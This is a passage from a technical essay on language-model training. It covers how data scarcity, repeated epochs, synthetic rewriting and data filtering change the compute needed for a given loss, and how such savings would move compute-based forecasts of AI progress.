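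*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce their results, and that reasonable changes to the fitting method can alter the conclusions. Careful tuning would remove one source of error, but Lourie and colleagues found that small errors still compound when researchers extend a law to larger models. The largest model used for any fit in the table has 16 billion parameters, so applying even the better-agreed ratios to frontier models requires extrapolation.

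## How much extra compute does a shortage of text cost?

The Chinchilla law does not account for repeated text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated text helps. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and were trained for up to 1,500 epochs. In some runs, the researchers held model size and compute fixed and varied the number of distinct tokens, U. In others, they fixed U and varied the model size and the number of epochs.

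Their best-known result is that training on the same text for about four epochs works nearly as well as training on fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion. But loss falls so slowly at this scale that lowering it by 0.5% takes a fair amount of compute. By the scaling law in the same paper, a developer with plenty of fresh text could match the four-epoch model with about 17% less compute.

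### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that a token loses a fixed share of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. Adding up the repeats gives an effective number of tokens, which replaces D in the Chinchilla law:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the best fit was about 15.4. For a pool of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives:

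| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 60 | 6 trillion | 1.61 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion |

Extra parameters lose value in the same way, but faster. However large a model is, it performs at most like one 6.3 times the compute-optimal size for its number of distinct tokens.

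These two rules give the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss when text is scarce. The next table compares that minimum with the compute needed when text is plentiful. The last column repeats the earlier results for a single pass under the corrected Chinchilla law.

| Distinct text compared with the optimum | Best number of epochs | Compute with repeats | Compute in a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
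| Half | 2.3 | 1.07 times | 1.26 times |
| A quarter | 5.8 | 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| An eighth | 23 | 3.7 times | Cannot reach |
| A tenth | – | Cannot reach | Cannot reach |

Repeating text therefore avoids most of the extra compute that a mild shortage would otherwise require. A developer who already repeats text well would save only about 7% of the compute by doubling a pool of text that is half the optimal size. The extra compute rises steeply once the pool is below about a quarter of the optimal size.

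The lower rows are much less reliable than the upper ones. The fit accounts for 78% of the variation between runs, and it assumes that extra epochs never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that they sometimes do, and removed most of the runs in which this happened.

### When repeats and extra parameters do harm

The law that Bryant and Liu published in May 2026 allows for this:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

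h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the loss always lies between E and L₀. The three terms of h penalize too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. More epochs shrink only the second term, so even with unlimited training, h falls no lower than a/N^α + c × N^γ/U^δ. A larger model reduces the model-size term but increases the overfitting term, so every finite dataset has a best model size and a lowest reachable loss. Above that size, a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. On the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

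Bryant and Liu tested the law by predicting runs that used more compute or more distinct examples than the runs they had fitted. The law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, which included five published sets of language-model runs. But the best model size can change a lot with the training recipe.

Weight decay has an especially large effect. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens. Its loss fell from 3.88 with the usual weight decay of 0.1 to 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and the learning rate and number of epochs tuned to match.

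The recipe also affects whether a developer with spare compute should add epochs or parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. In their test, which used 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and 25 billion distinct tokens, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla law suggested had a lower loss than one of the suggested size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds an overfitting penalty and instead recommends a larger model trained for fewer epochs once compute exceeds a certain amount.

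### Do large models get less from repeats?

Muennighoff and colleagues used one value of R\* for every model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it vary and found that repeats are worth less to larger models, and less when there are already many tokens per parameter. Their fit is

R\* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

where K is about 56,000. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, this puts R\* at about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, so endless repetition could make its text worth about five times as much. For a model with 70 billion parameters, R\* is about 0.6, and the text could never be worth more than about 1.6 times its actual size. Even at five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual optimum, repetition could only about double the value of the larger model's text. The shortage would then cost far more than the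 1.4 times in the table above.

The figures for 70 billion parameters are a long extrapolation, because the largest model Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million. The exponents are also highly uncertain. But letting R\* vary improved the fit, and a law fitted only to their two smallest sizes predicted results for models up to 20 times larger fairly well. Xu and colleagues also found that the penalty for having little text grows with model size. On this evidence, four epochs is a reasonable rule for models of a few billion parameters, but it may not hold for the largest ones.

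### What unlimited compute can buy

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go on a fixed pool of text if compute is unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline already trained large models on repeated text and tuned the number of epochs and parameters, but it kept the usual weight decay. They then raised weight decay to as much as 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and added ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

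Each gain is the number of times as much text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. We calculate the compute figures below with the 6ND rule. We assume that each model in the ensemble trained for 16 epochs, following the paper's rule of doubling the epochs for ensembles.

| Recipe | Equivalent increase in text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters, 8 epochs | 2.09 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
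| Five such models, 16 epochs each | 3.75 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Limit for ever larger single models | 2.29 times | No limit |
| Limit for ever more and larger models | 5.17 times | No limit |

Going from the single model in the first row to the ensemble in the second takes ten times the compute and has the same effect as having 1.8 times as much text. Both are also far from compute-optimal. A Chinchilla-style run on 200 million tokens would use a model with 10 million parameters and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The single model took about 1,100 times that much compute, and the ensemble about 11,000 times. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly found that, with 100 million tokens, reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times the compute of the best single-epoch run.

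With strong weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the usual weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. Bryant and Liu's law predicts that results worsen past a certain model size. These runs show that this size depends on regularization, and Kim and colleagues had not reached it with their best recipe.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a new model, the student, trains on a mix of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. A student with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight models its own size. Distillation adds to training compute because the developer has to train all eight models in the ensemble, generate the text and then train the student.

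Kim and colleagues' most striking figure comes from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of the gain comes from tuning. With 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings.

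Masking gives a smaller gain for less compute. Xu and colleagues trained models on each passage twice per step, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay gave about the same benefit as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, and it roughly doubled the compute per step.

### Mixture-of-experts models need more text per active parameter

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its training compute therefore depends only on its active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The experts a token skips still add to what the model can store, so it usually predicts better than a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with the same number of active parameters.

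Under the Chinchilla law, mixture-of-experts models save compute but not text. Suppose one performs as well as a dense model with three times as many active parameters. It needs just as many tokens to reach the same loss, because the text penalty has not changed. Compute therefore falls by two thirds, and the best ratio rises from about 20 tokens per active parameter to about 60.

A developer would probably use some of the saving to train a better model. With the original compute budget, the best amount of text in this example is about 1.7 times what the dense model needed. The factor of three is an illustration, and the true figure depends on the design and the number of experts. But with any such gain, developers run short of text at a lower level of compute. Mixture-of-experts models may also benefit less from repeated text, since their additional parameters give them more capacity to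 memorize it.

### How much text is left?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of distinct text and would grow by about 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available. After allowing for quality, access and training for several epochs, Epoch AI estimated that the usable supply in 2030 would be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

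The date when training runs exhaust the supply of text depends on how fast the runs grow. Epoch AI projects that training compute will rise about fourfold a year and reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 800 trillion tokens. If growth continued at that rate, the largest runs would exhaust the supply in about 2029 on the low estimate and about 2035 on the high estimate. At 60 tokens per active parameter, a run with the same compute needs about 1.4 quadrillion tokens, and both dates arrive most of a year earlier.

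The supply estimate already includes repeated text, so multiplying it by the value of four epochs would count repetition twice. If large models do get much less from repeats, as Qin and colleagues' law implies, the estimate's allowance for repetition may be too large. Forecasts of when text will run out also have a poor record. Muennighoff and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, and developers have kept training larger models since.

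Text in many languages and specialist subjects has long been scarce. In one web collection, filtering leaves only around 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Developers can sometimes make up for this with other kinds of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code without lowering its average score on English tasks.

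### Does synthetic text relieve the shortage?

Developers also use language models to write new training text, often by rewriting existing documents as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. This increases the number of distinct tokens, but it takes compute that most studies leave out. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count it as

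C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × f × D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and f is the share of training tokens that are rewritten. The 4 covers reading each original token and writing each new one. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 10N operations and a repeated one takes 6N. Rewriting then saves compute only if a rewritten token is worth at least 1.67 repeated ones.

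Roberts and colleagues tested this with 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text, so that most of what the rewriter had learned came from that text. They then compared mixtures of original and rewritten text at equal total compute. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture reached a lower loss than any amount of training on the original text alone. For the largest model, the best mixture was 13% rewrites when there was enough compute for three epochs, and 71% when there was enough for 24. With the larger budget, about a third of the compute went into generating text.

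Their compute total leaves out training the rewriter, which takes the equivalent of one more epoch. That adds about 4% to a budget of 24 epochs but a third to a budget of three. The runs on original text alone began to overfit after three epochs. Kim and colleagues' heavily regularized models did best with 8 to 16 epochs, so stronger regularization might have narrowed the gap.

A small model can rewrite training text for a much larger one using relatively little compute. Roberts and colleagues also trained a 22-billion-parameter model for 10²² FLOP with 32% of its text rewritten by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Generating the rewritten text took less than 2% of the compute. The model reached an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte on a varied set of test texts, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on original text.

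Natural text was plentiful in that experiment, so the gain came from different examples rather than a larger supply. Training the rewriter had taken about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times the compute used to train the model it helped. The rewriter had been trained on far more code than the educational text contained, and programming languages showed the largest improvement, from 1.106 to 0.694. One standard sample of English web text showed no improvement (0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them). Much of the gain may therefore come from knowledge the rewriter gained from its own training data.

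Much more extra compute is needed when a large model writes training text for a small one. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the results. This worked as well as having 1.48 times as much original text. Their best method, which split each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each part leads to the next, raised that figure to 1.80. The simple rewrites averaged 708 tokens each, and writing them took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten times the compute needed to train the small model for 16 epochs on the original text.

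It is unclear whether rewriting still helps the largest models when text is scarce. Qin and colleagues' fitted law predicts that paraphrases become ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, even when the compute used to generate them isn't counted. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this, but it had plenty of natural text, and their experiments with limited text stopped at 3 billion parameters.

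## Does selecting from a larger pool of data save compute?

Most of the experiments so far enlarged a dataset with examples of the same average quality. A developer who has far more text than one training run needs can instead rank it and train on the best part. The pool (U) is then larger, but the model may need to process fewer tokens (D) because it learns more from each one. Selection is probably the main way that plentiful data saves compute in practice, since web crawls contain hundreds of trillions of tokens, including a lot of spam and duplicated text.

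### Which examples to keep

Error usually falls slowly as a dataset grows, and going from 3% to 2% can take ten times as many examples. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happens because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned. The paper examines how much a developer could gain by pruning, which means discarding the least useful examples before training.

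Their theory covers a linear classifier that learns to copy another linear classifier from randomly chosen points. The difficulty score is a point's distance from the boundary between the two classes. Points far from the boundary are easy and show roughly where it lies, while points close to it are hard and help locate it exactly.

When there are many examples per parameter, it is best to keep the hard ones, because the learner can easily find the rough position and only the hard examples add much. When examples are scarce, keeping only the hard ones does worse than keeping a random subset, because the learner has not yet found the rough position and the easy examples are more useful.

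The theory also predicts that training on the same number of examples gives lower error if they are selected from a larger pool. With a perfect difficulty score, error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, as long as the developer keeps a smaller share as the pool grows. If the share stays fixed, error soon returns to its usual slow decline.

Real scores are imperfect because they come from a model that has only partly learned the task. If that model's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

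Sorscher and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the dataset grew. On the much larger ImageNet, the best scoring methods let them drop about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative images, which left less to prune. Fine-tuning allowed more pruning, and a pretrained network did as well when fine-tuned on a tenth of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

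Dropping 20% of the images saves 20% of the compute if the number of epochs stays the same. Networks often did better with extra epochs on the pruned set, and those epochs use up part of the saving. However, their benefit levelled off before the pruned runs had used as much compute as the full ones.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that difficulty scores generally work badly when a developer keeps 30% of the examples or less, so they cannot produce the faster scaling that the theory predicts. Filters for web text routinely keep much less than 30% and still help. One likely reason is that raw web text contains far more worthless material than a curated image collection.

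### Compute multipliers from filtered web text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared data filters by keeping the model and training recipe fixed and changing only the training text. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam and non-English text, and removed duplicates in a separate step. A small classifier then scored each remaining document by its resemblance to a set of instructions with answers and to popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

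Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of these documents. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.3% on MMLU after training on 140 billion of these tokens. The same kind of model scored 37.3% after training on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, so using DCLM-Baseline at least halved the compute needed to reach that score.

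The paper's best-known comparison shows a larger saving. A 7-billion-parameter model came close to Llama 3 8B (64% against 66% on MMLU) with 6.6 times less compute. But the 7B model's training data also included code and mathematics from other sources, and Llama 3 8B is heavily overtrained, so it is easy to beat on training compute.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a filter that ranks documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and keeps the top 10% of tokens. The researchers trained more than 500 models and fitted scaling laws to compare the compute needed to reach the same average score with each dataset. The table gives the compute multipliers, which are the factors by which selection reduced that compute.

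| Selected text | Baseline | Share of pool kept | Performance matched | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 1.6% | MMLU | At least 2 |
| DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 1.6%, plus other sources | Similar average on 53 tasks | 6.6 |
| BETR on RefinedWeb | Whole RefinedWeb pool | 10% | Average on ten benchmarks | 4.7 |
| BETR on RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | 10% | Average on ten benchmarks | 1.8 |
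| BETR on Nemotron-CC | Whole Nemotron-CC pool | 10% | Average on ten benchmarks | 4.7 |
| BETR on Nemotron-CC | DCLM-Baseline's filter | 10% | Average on ten benchmarks | 2.5 |
| BETR on Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset | 10% | Average on ten benchmarks | 2.8 |

The "whole pool" baselines used data that was already partly filtered. The RefinedWeb pool has 24 trillion tokens, a tenth of the raw crawl it came from. So at these budgets, the multiplier over raw web text would probably be higher than 4.7.

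*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares public datasets from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one raised the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks as much as using 12 times the compute would. Switching from a 2019 model recipe to a 2025 one was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. Changing both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, well below the 44 times obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

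The 12-fold gain comes from wider crawls and better extraction of text from web pages as well as from filtering. According to the essay, better data may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poor text too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability may come from better data, but calls the existing estimates very uncertain.

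### Do the gains extend beyond the benchmarks?

The multiplier depends heavily on the test. On Nemotron-CC, BETR's multiplier relative to the whole pool was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 5.2 on MMLU, and 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. BETR worked about equally well whether it targeted the practice questions or the test questions.

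Selecting text that resembles a benchmark still favors that benchmark. The BETR researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens selected in different ways, then tested them on the ten main benchmarks and 39 others:

| Filter | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the other 39 |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
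| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

BETR's lead over DCLM-Baseline nearly disappears when the filter and the test use different benchmarks. When BETR targeted the ten benchmarks, the model did worse than DCLM-Baseline on the other 39. The 1.8-fold saving therefore holds for the targeted tasks but not in general. DCLM-Baseline's advantage may also be partly specific to common benchmarks, since its developers chose the filter by testing candidates on them.

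*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with classifiers that compare web pages with a high-quality reference set. As the filter became stricter, scores on ARC-Easy generally rose, but for most reference sets the model's loss on the reference text first fell and then rose. For two of the sets, strict filtering gave a higher loss than no filtering.

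This is because these classifiers favor documents that are likely in the reference set and unlikely in ordinary web text. So they select for only the most distinctive part of the reference set, which happens to be closer to the benchmarks than the rest. A filter can therefore look excellent on an equal-performance curve based on benchmark scores but poor on one based on loss.

Filtering can also reduce loss, at least on small compute budgets. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, all five filtered versions of the text gave a lower loss than the unfiltered text when compute was scarce, though large enough models eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

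### Why the best filter depends on the budget

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this with models that match images to captions. They compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the roughly 10% that a common filter keeps. After processing 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results, because by then the other model had seen each filtered example more than 30 times.

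Goyal and colleagues modeled error as falling with the number of examples n in proportion to nᵇ. A more negative b means that error falls faster. They assumed that b shrinks toward zero with each repeat:

b after k repeats = b × (½)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats after which b has halved. The best tenth of the data started with b = −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth with −0.10. After four epochs, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass. The fitted law predicts that ImageNet accuracy is highest when keeping the top 10% of the data for up to 100 million examples processed, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

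A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the best filter changes. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens. On the first pass, the best tenth is worth 10 points of learning, and each of the next two tenths is worth 6, where more points mean a lower loss. Each further pass is worth 80% of the one before. The last column shows the 10% filter's results with a pool of 3 trillion tokens of the same quality.

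| Tokens processed | Top 10% of 1 trillion | Top 30% of 1 trillion | Top 10% of 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 24.4 (3 epochs) | 22.0 (1 epoch) | 30.0 (1 epoch) |
| 600 billion | 36.9 (6 epochs) | 39.6 (2 epochs) | 54.0 (2 epochs) |
| 900 billion | 43.3 (9 epochs) | 53.7 (3 epochs) | 73.2 (3 epochs) |

With a pool of 1 trillion tokens, the 10% filter gives the best score on the smallest training budget but not on the larger ones, and its score cannot exceed 50 points however long training lasts. The larger pool lets the developer filter strictly with fewer repeats. Training on 244 billion tokens from it matches the smaller pool's best result at 300 billion, which saves 19% of the compute for a model of the same size. At 900 billion tokens, the saving is 34%. In this example, the larger pool saves a greater share of compute when the training run is longer.

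Repetition is not the only reason to loosen a filter. In the BETR experiments, no model saw any text twice, yet the best share to keep still rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. Larger models seem better able to learn from varied, noisy text. The fitted rule is

best share to keep (%) = 0.00004 × C^0.25

The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the experiments used far less compute, and the trend may well change before then. The rule also assumes compute-optimal training. When the researchers kept the model size fixed and added more tokens, the best share rose much more slowly, so strict filters may stay useful for longer in overtrained models.

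Removing the worst web text still seems worthwhile at much larger compute budgets. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares raw Common Crawl with the RefinedWeb filter, which keeps 13% of it. With a 1-billion-parameter model, training on the raw text gave better results than training on the filtered text after about one epoch for a pool of 670 million tokens, three epochs for 2 billion, and ten for 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl puts the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training run the paper cites.

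Even very poor text can help a large enough model that trains for long enough. A model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when the researchers added other web documents with their words shuffled. Below the crossover, though, filtering still saves compute, and the researchers expect it to remain important while compute is the bottleneck.

### The compute needed to choose

Scoring text takes compute as well. A scoring model with S parameters uses about 2S operations to read a token. If the developer keeps a share k of the pool, each token kept requires reading 1/k tokens, so selection adds

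2S / k

operations per token kept, compared with 6N for training on it once. Suppose a developer keeps 10% of the text for a 7-billion-parameter model. A scorer with 100 million parameters adds about 5% to the compute. A scorer as large as the model itself would take more than three times as much compute as the training, which would cancel most of the savings in the table of multipliers. The added share falls if the model trains on the selected text for several epochs or if other models use the same selection.

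Simple scorers work well. BETR compares only a sample of less than 0.1% of the documents directly with benchmark questions, then trains a small word-based classifier to score the rest. Replacing this classifier with a language model of 302 million parameters did not improve the results. Li and colleagues also found that a simple classifier beat asking a language model whether each document was useful.

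*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the total compute used for a more elaborate filter, designed to build safeguards into openly released models. The total was less than 1% of training compute, even including the use of a 70-billion-parameter model to generate data for the filter. Such figures leave out the compute used to search for a good filter. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, but many later training runs can benefit from that search.

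Some of the image-pruning scores take much more compute. One method trains about ten networks for about ten epochs each, or roughly 100 epochs on the full dataset, and measures their errors on every example. If the scores let a developer drop half the data from a 200-epoch run, that saves the equivalent of 100 full-dataset epochs. The developer therefore saves no compute overall unless other runs use the same scores.

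A developer can also choose examples during training. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Selective-Backprop, in which the network makes a prediction for every example but usually skips the backward pass when the error is small. The backward pass is about two thirds of the compute, so skipping it saves at most that much. In one experiment, about 70% fewer backward passes halved training time. On three small image datasets, the method reached target error rates up to 3.5 times faster than ordinary training.

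Part of this speedup may be due to how the ordinary run was trained. In the experiment that halved training time, the target was an error rate 1.2 times the final error of ordinary training. An ordinary run with a shorter learning-rate schedule, tuned for that easier target, might also have reached it sooner. Jiang and colleagues found that their methods gave most of the best results across a range of time budgets, but they kept the original training settings, so it is uncertain how much time the methods would save if those settings were fully retuned.

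The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes that elaborate selection saves more compute than it uses only when the results are used at large scale or repeatedly, for example when a small model selects text for larger ones. It finds that simple rules or even random sampling use compute more efficiently when budgets are limited.

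## How far would a saving move forecasts based on compute?

Forecasters who use compute first estimate how much training compute a capability needs. They then project how much the largest training runs will use each year and find the first year in which that is enough. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap is 200-fold. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will close the gap in ln 200 / ln 5, or about 3.3 years. A method that needs a third of the compute would reduce the gap to about 67-fold and the time to close it to about 2.6 years.

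### Where data enter the estimates

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. Its central estimates assume a neural network that uses roughly as much computation per second as a human brain. The compute needed to train it is

(operations per second of experience) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

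The operations per second rise with the number of parameters. The seconds per example are how long the model must act before its performance can be scored. This might be a second for predicting a word and months for running a project, and Cotra considered values from seconds to years. The number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs 6.3 times as many examples and 63 times the compute.

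In this formula, "more data" means processing more examples (D), which always raises the compute requirement. The formula has no term for the size of the pool (U), so it can't be used to estimate a saving from having more text. Better examples would lower the number needed, but the assumed length of an example matters far more. Going from one second to one hour multiplies the compute by 3,600, which would take about five years to make up if compute grew fivefold a year. Some of Cotra's other anchors don't use the number of examples at all and are based instead on, for instance, the computation in a human childhood or in the whole of evolution.

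Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from a scaling law for language models instead of from the brain. Its premise is that a model can do a task if nobody can tell its written work from a human expert's. In the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss, L − E, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of human text. It is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets when deciding whether a human or the model wrote a passage. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3, units of evidence. For a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters, L − E is about 0.16, so about 14 tokens are enough. Human judges need many more tokens, which the method allows for.

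A model needs a lower reducible loss to pass for human over longer passages, and that loss falls slowly as compute increases. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, L − E is proportional to C^−0.178, so passages ten times as long require about 400,000 times the compute. A threefold saving in compute would lengthen the passages by only about 22%. The forecast therefore depends much more on how long a passage has to be than on any likely saving from data.

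Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* treats the estimated compute requirement as an upper bound, so it scales the distribution of requirements by 5/7 around 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. This reduces a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰, which brings the date forward by nearly three years if compute grows fivefold a year. The estimate also depends on data, because the scaling law assumes one pass over fresh text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP needs about 1.8 quadrillion tokens. A developer with much less data would need more compute than the method estimates.

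### Why Chinchilla seemed to move timelines both ways

The Chinchilla result can shorten or lengthen a forecast, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed.

If a forecast predicts when models will reach a given loss, the saving brings that date forward. According to the corrected formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on about 890 billion tokens could match the loss of DeepMind's Gopher with half the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that moves the date forward by about five months.

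If the forecast is for a model of a given size, as in Cotra's main estimates, training that model at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter instead of GPT-3's 1.7 takes about 12 times the compute, which moves the forecast date a year and a half later. The model would also be better than a same-sized one trained on less text, so a forecaster who keeps the size fixed should ask whether the capability still needs a model that large.

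The higher ratio also means that developers run short of text at a lower level of compute. This is a separate reason for longer timelines, whichever target the forecaster uses.

### Turning a saving into years

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by gᵗ over t years. A k-fold saving does the work of the time in which compute would have grown k-fold, so it moves the date forward by

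ln k / ln g years

As long as compute grows at a steady rate, the saving moves the forecast earlier by the same number of months whether the capability is two years away or twenty.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives three growth rates a forecaster might use. Compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, which is how fast compute would grow if spending on chips stayed flat.

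| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | 2-fold saving | 3-fold saving | 10-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.5 | AI chips sold each quarter | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 4.5 | Training compute, slightly below trend | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Training compute, on trend | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 15 | Training compute, plus threefold software progress | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

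The last row applies to forecasts that also count improvements in software. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year while physical compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The same saving then brings the forecast date forward by less than it would if growth were slower.

The savings found so far would mostly move a forecast by months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer who already repeats text well gains about two weeks by doubling a pool of text that was half the optimal size. Going from an eighth of the optimal text to the full amount would gain about ten months, though the fit behind that figure is poor. Selecting better text gains between four months and a year, based on the filtering multipliers of 1.8 and 4.7. Those multipliers come from benchmark scores, so they apply to a forecast only if filtering improves the forecast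 capability as much as it improves those scores. Training on more text than the optimum delays the date. A developer who overtrains as heavily as Meta did with Llama 3 8B uses over five times the minimum compute for the same loss, and so reaches that loss about a year later than it could have.

The effect of a faster trend, unlike that of a one-off saving, grows with the distance to the target. A target that needs a millionfold increase in compute and software together is 5.1 years away at a combined rate of 15-fold a year. If software improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, the combined rate is 30-fold and the target is 4.1 years away, a year sooner. For a target only a thousandfold away, the same change saves half a year. A one-off threefold saving brings either target about five months closer.

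Savings from data could become a trend if developers kept finding new ones. The comparison of web datasets from 2019 and 2025 found a 12-fold gain over six years, or about 1.5-fold a year. But each improvement behind that gain was a one-off. For example, a developer who has removed the duplicates from a crawl cannot gain by removing them again.

### Counting the same gain twice

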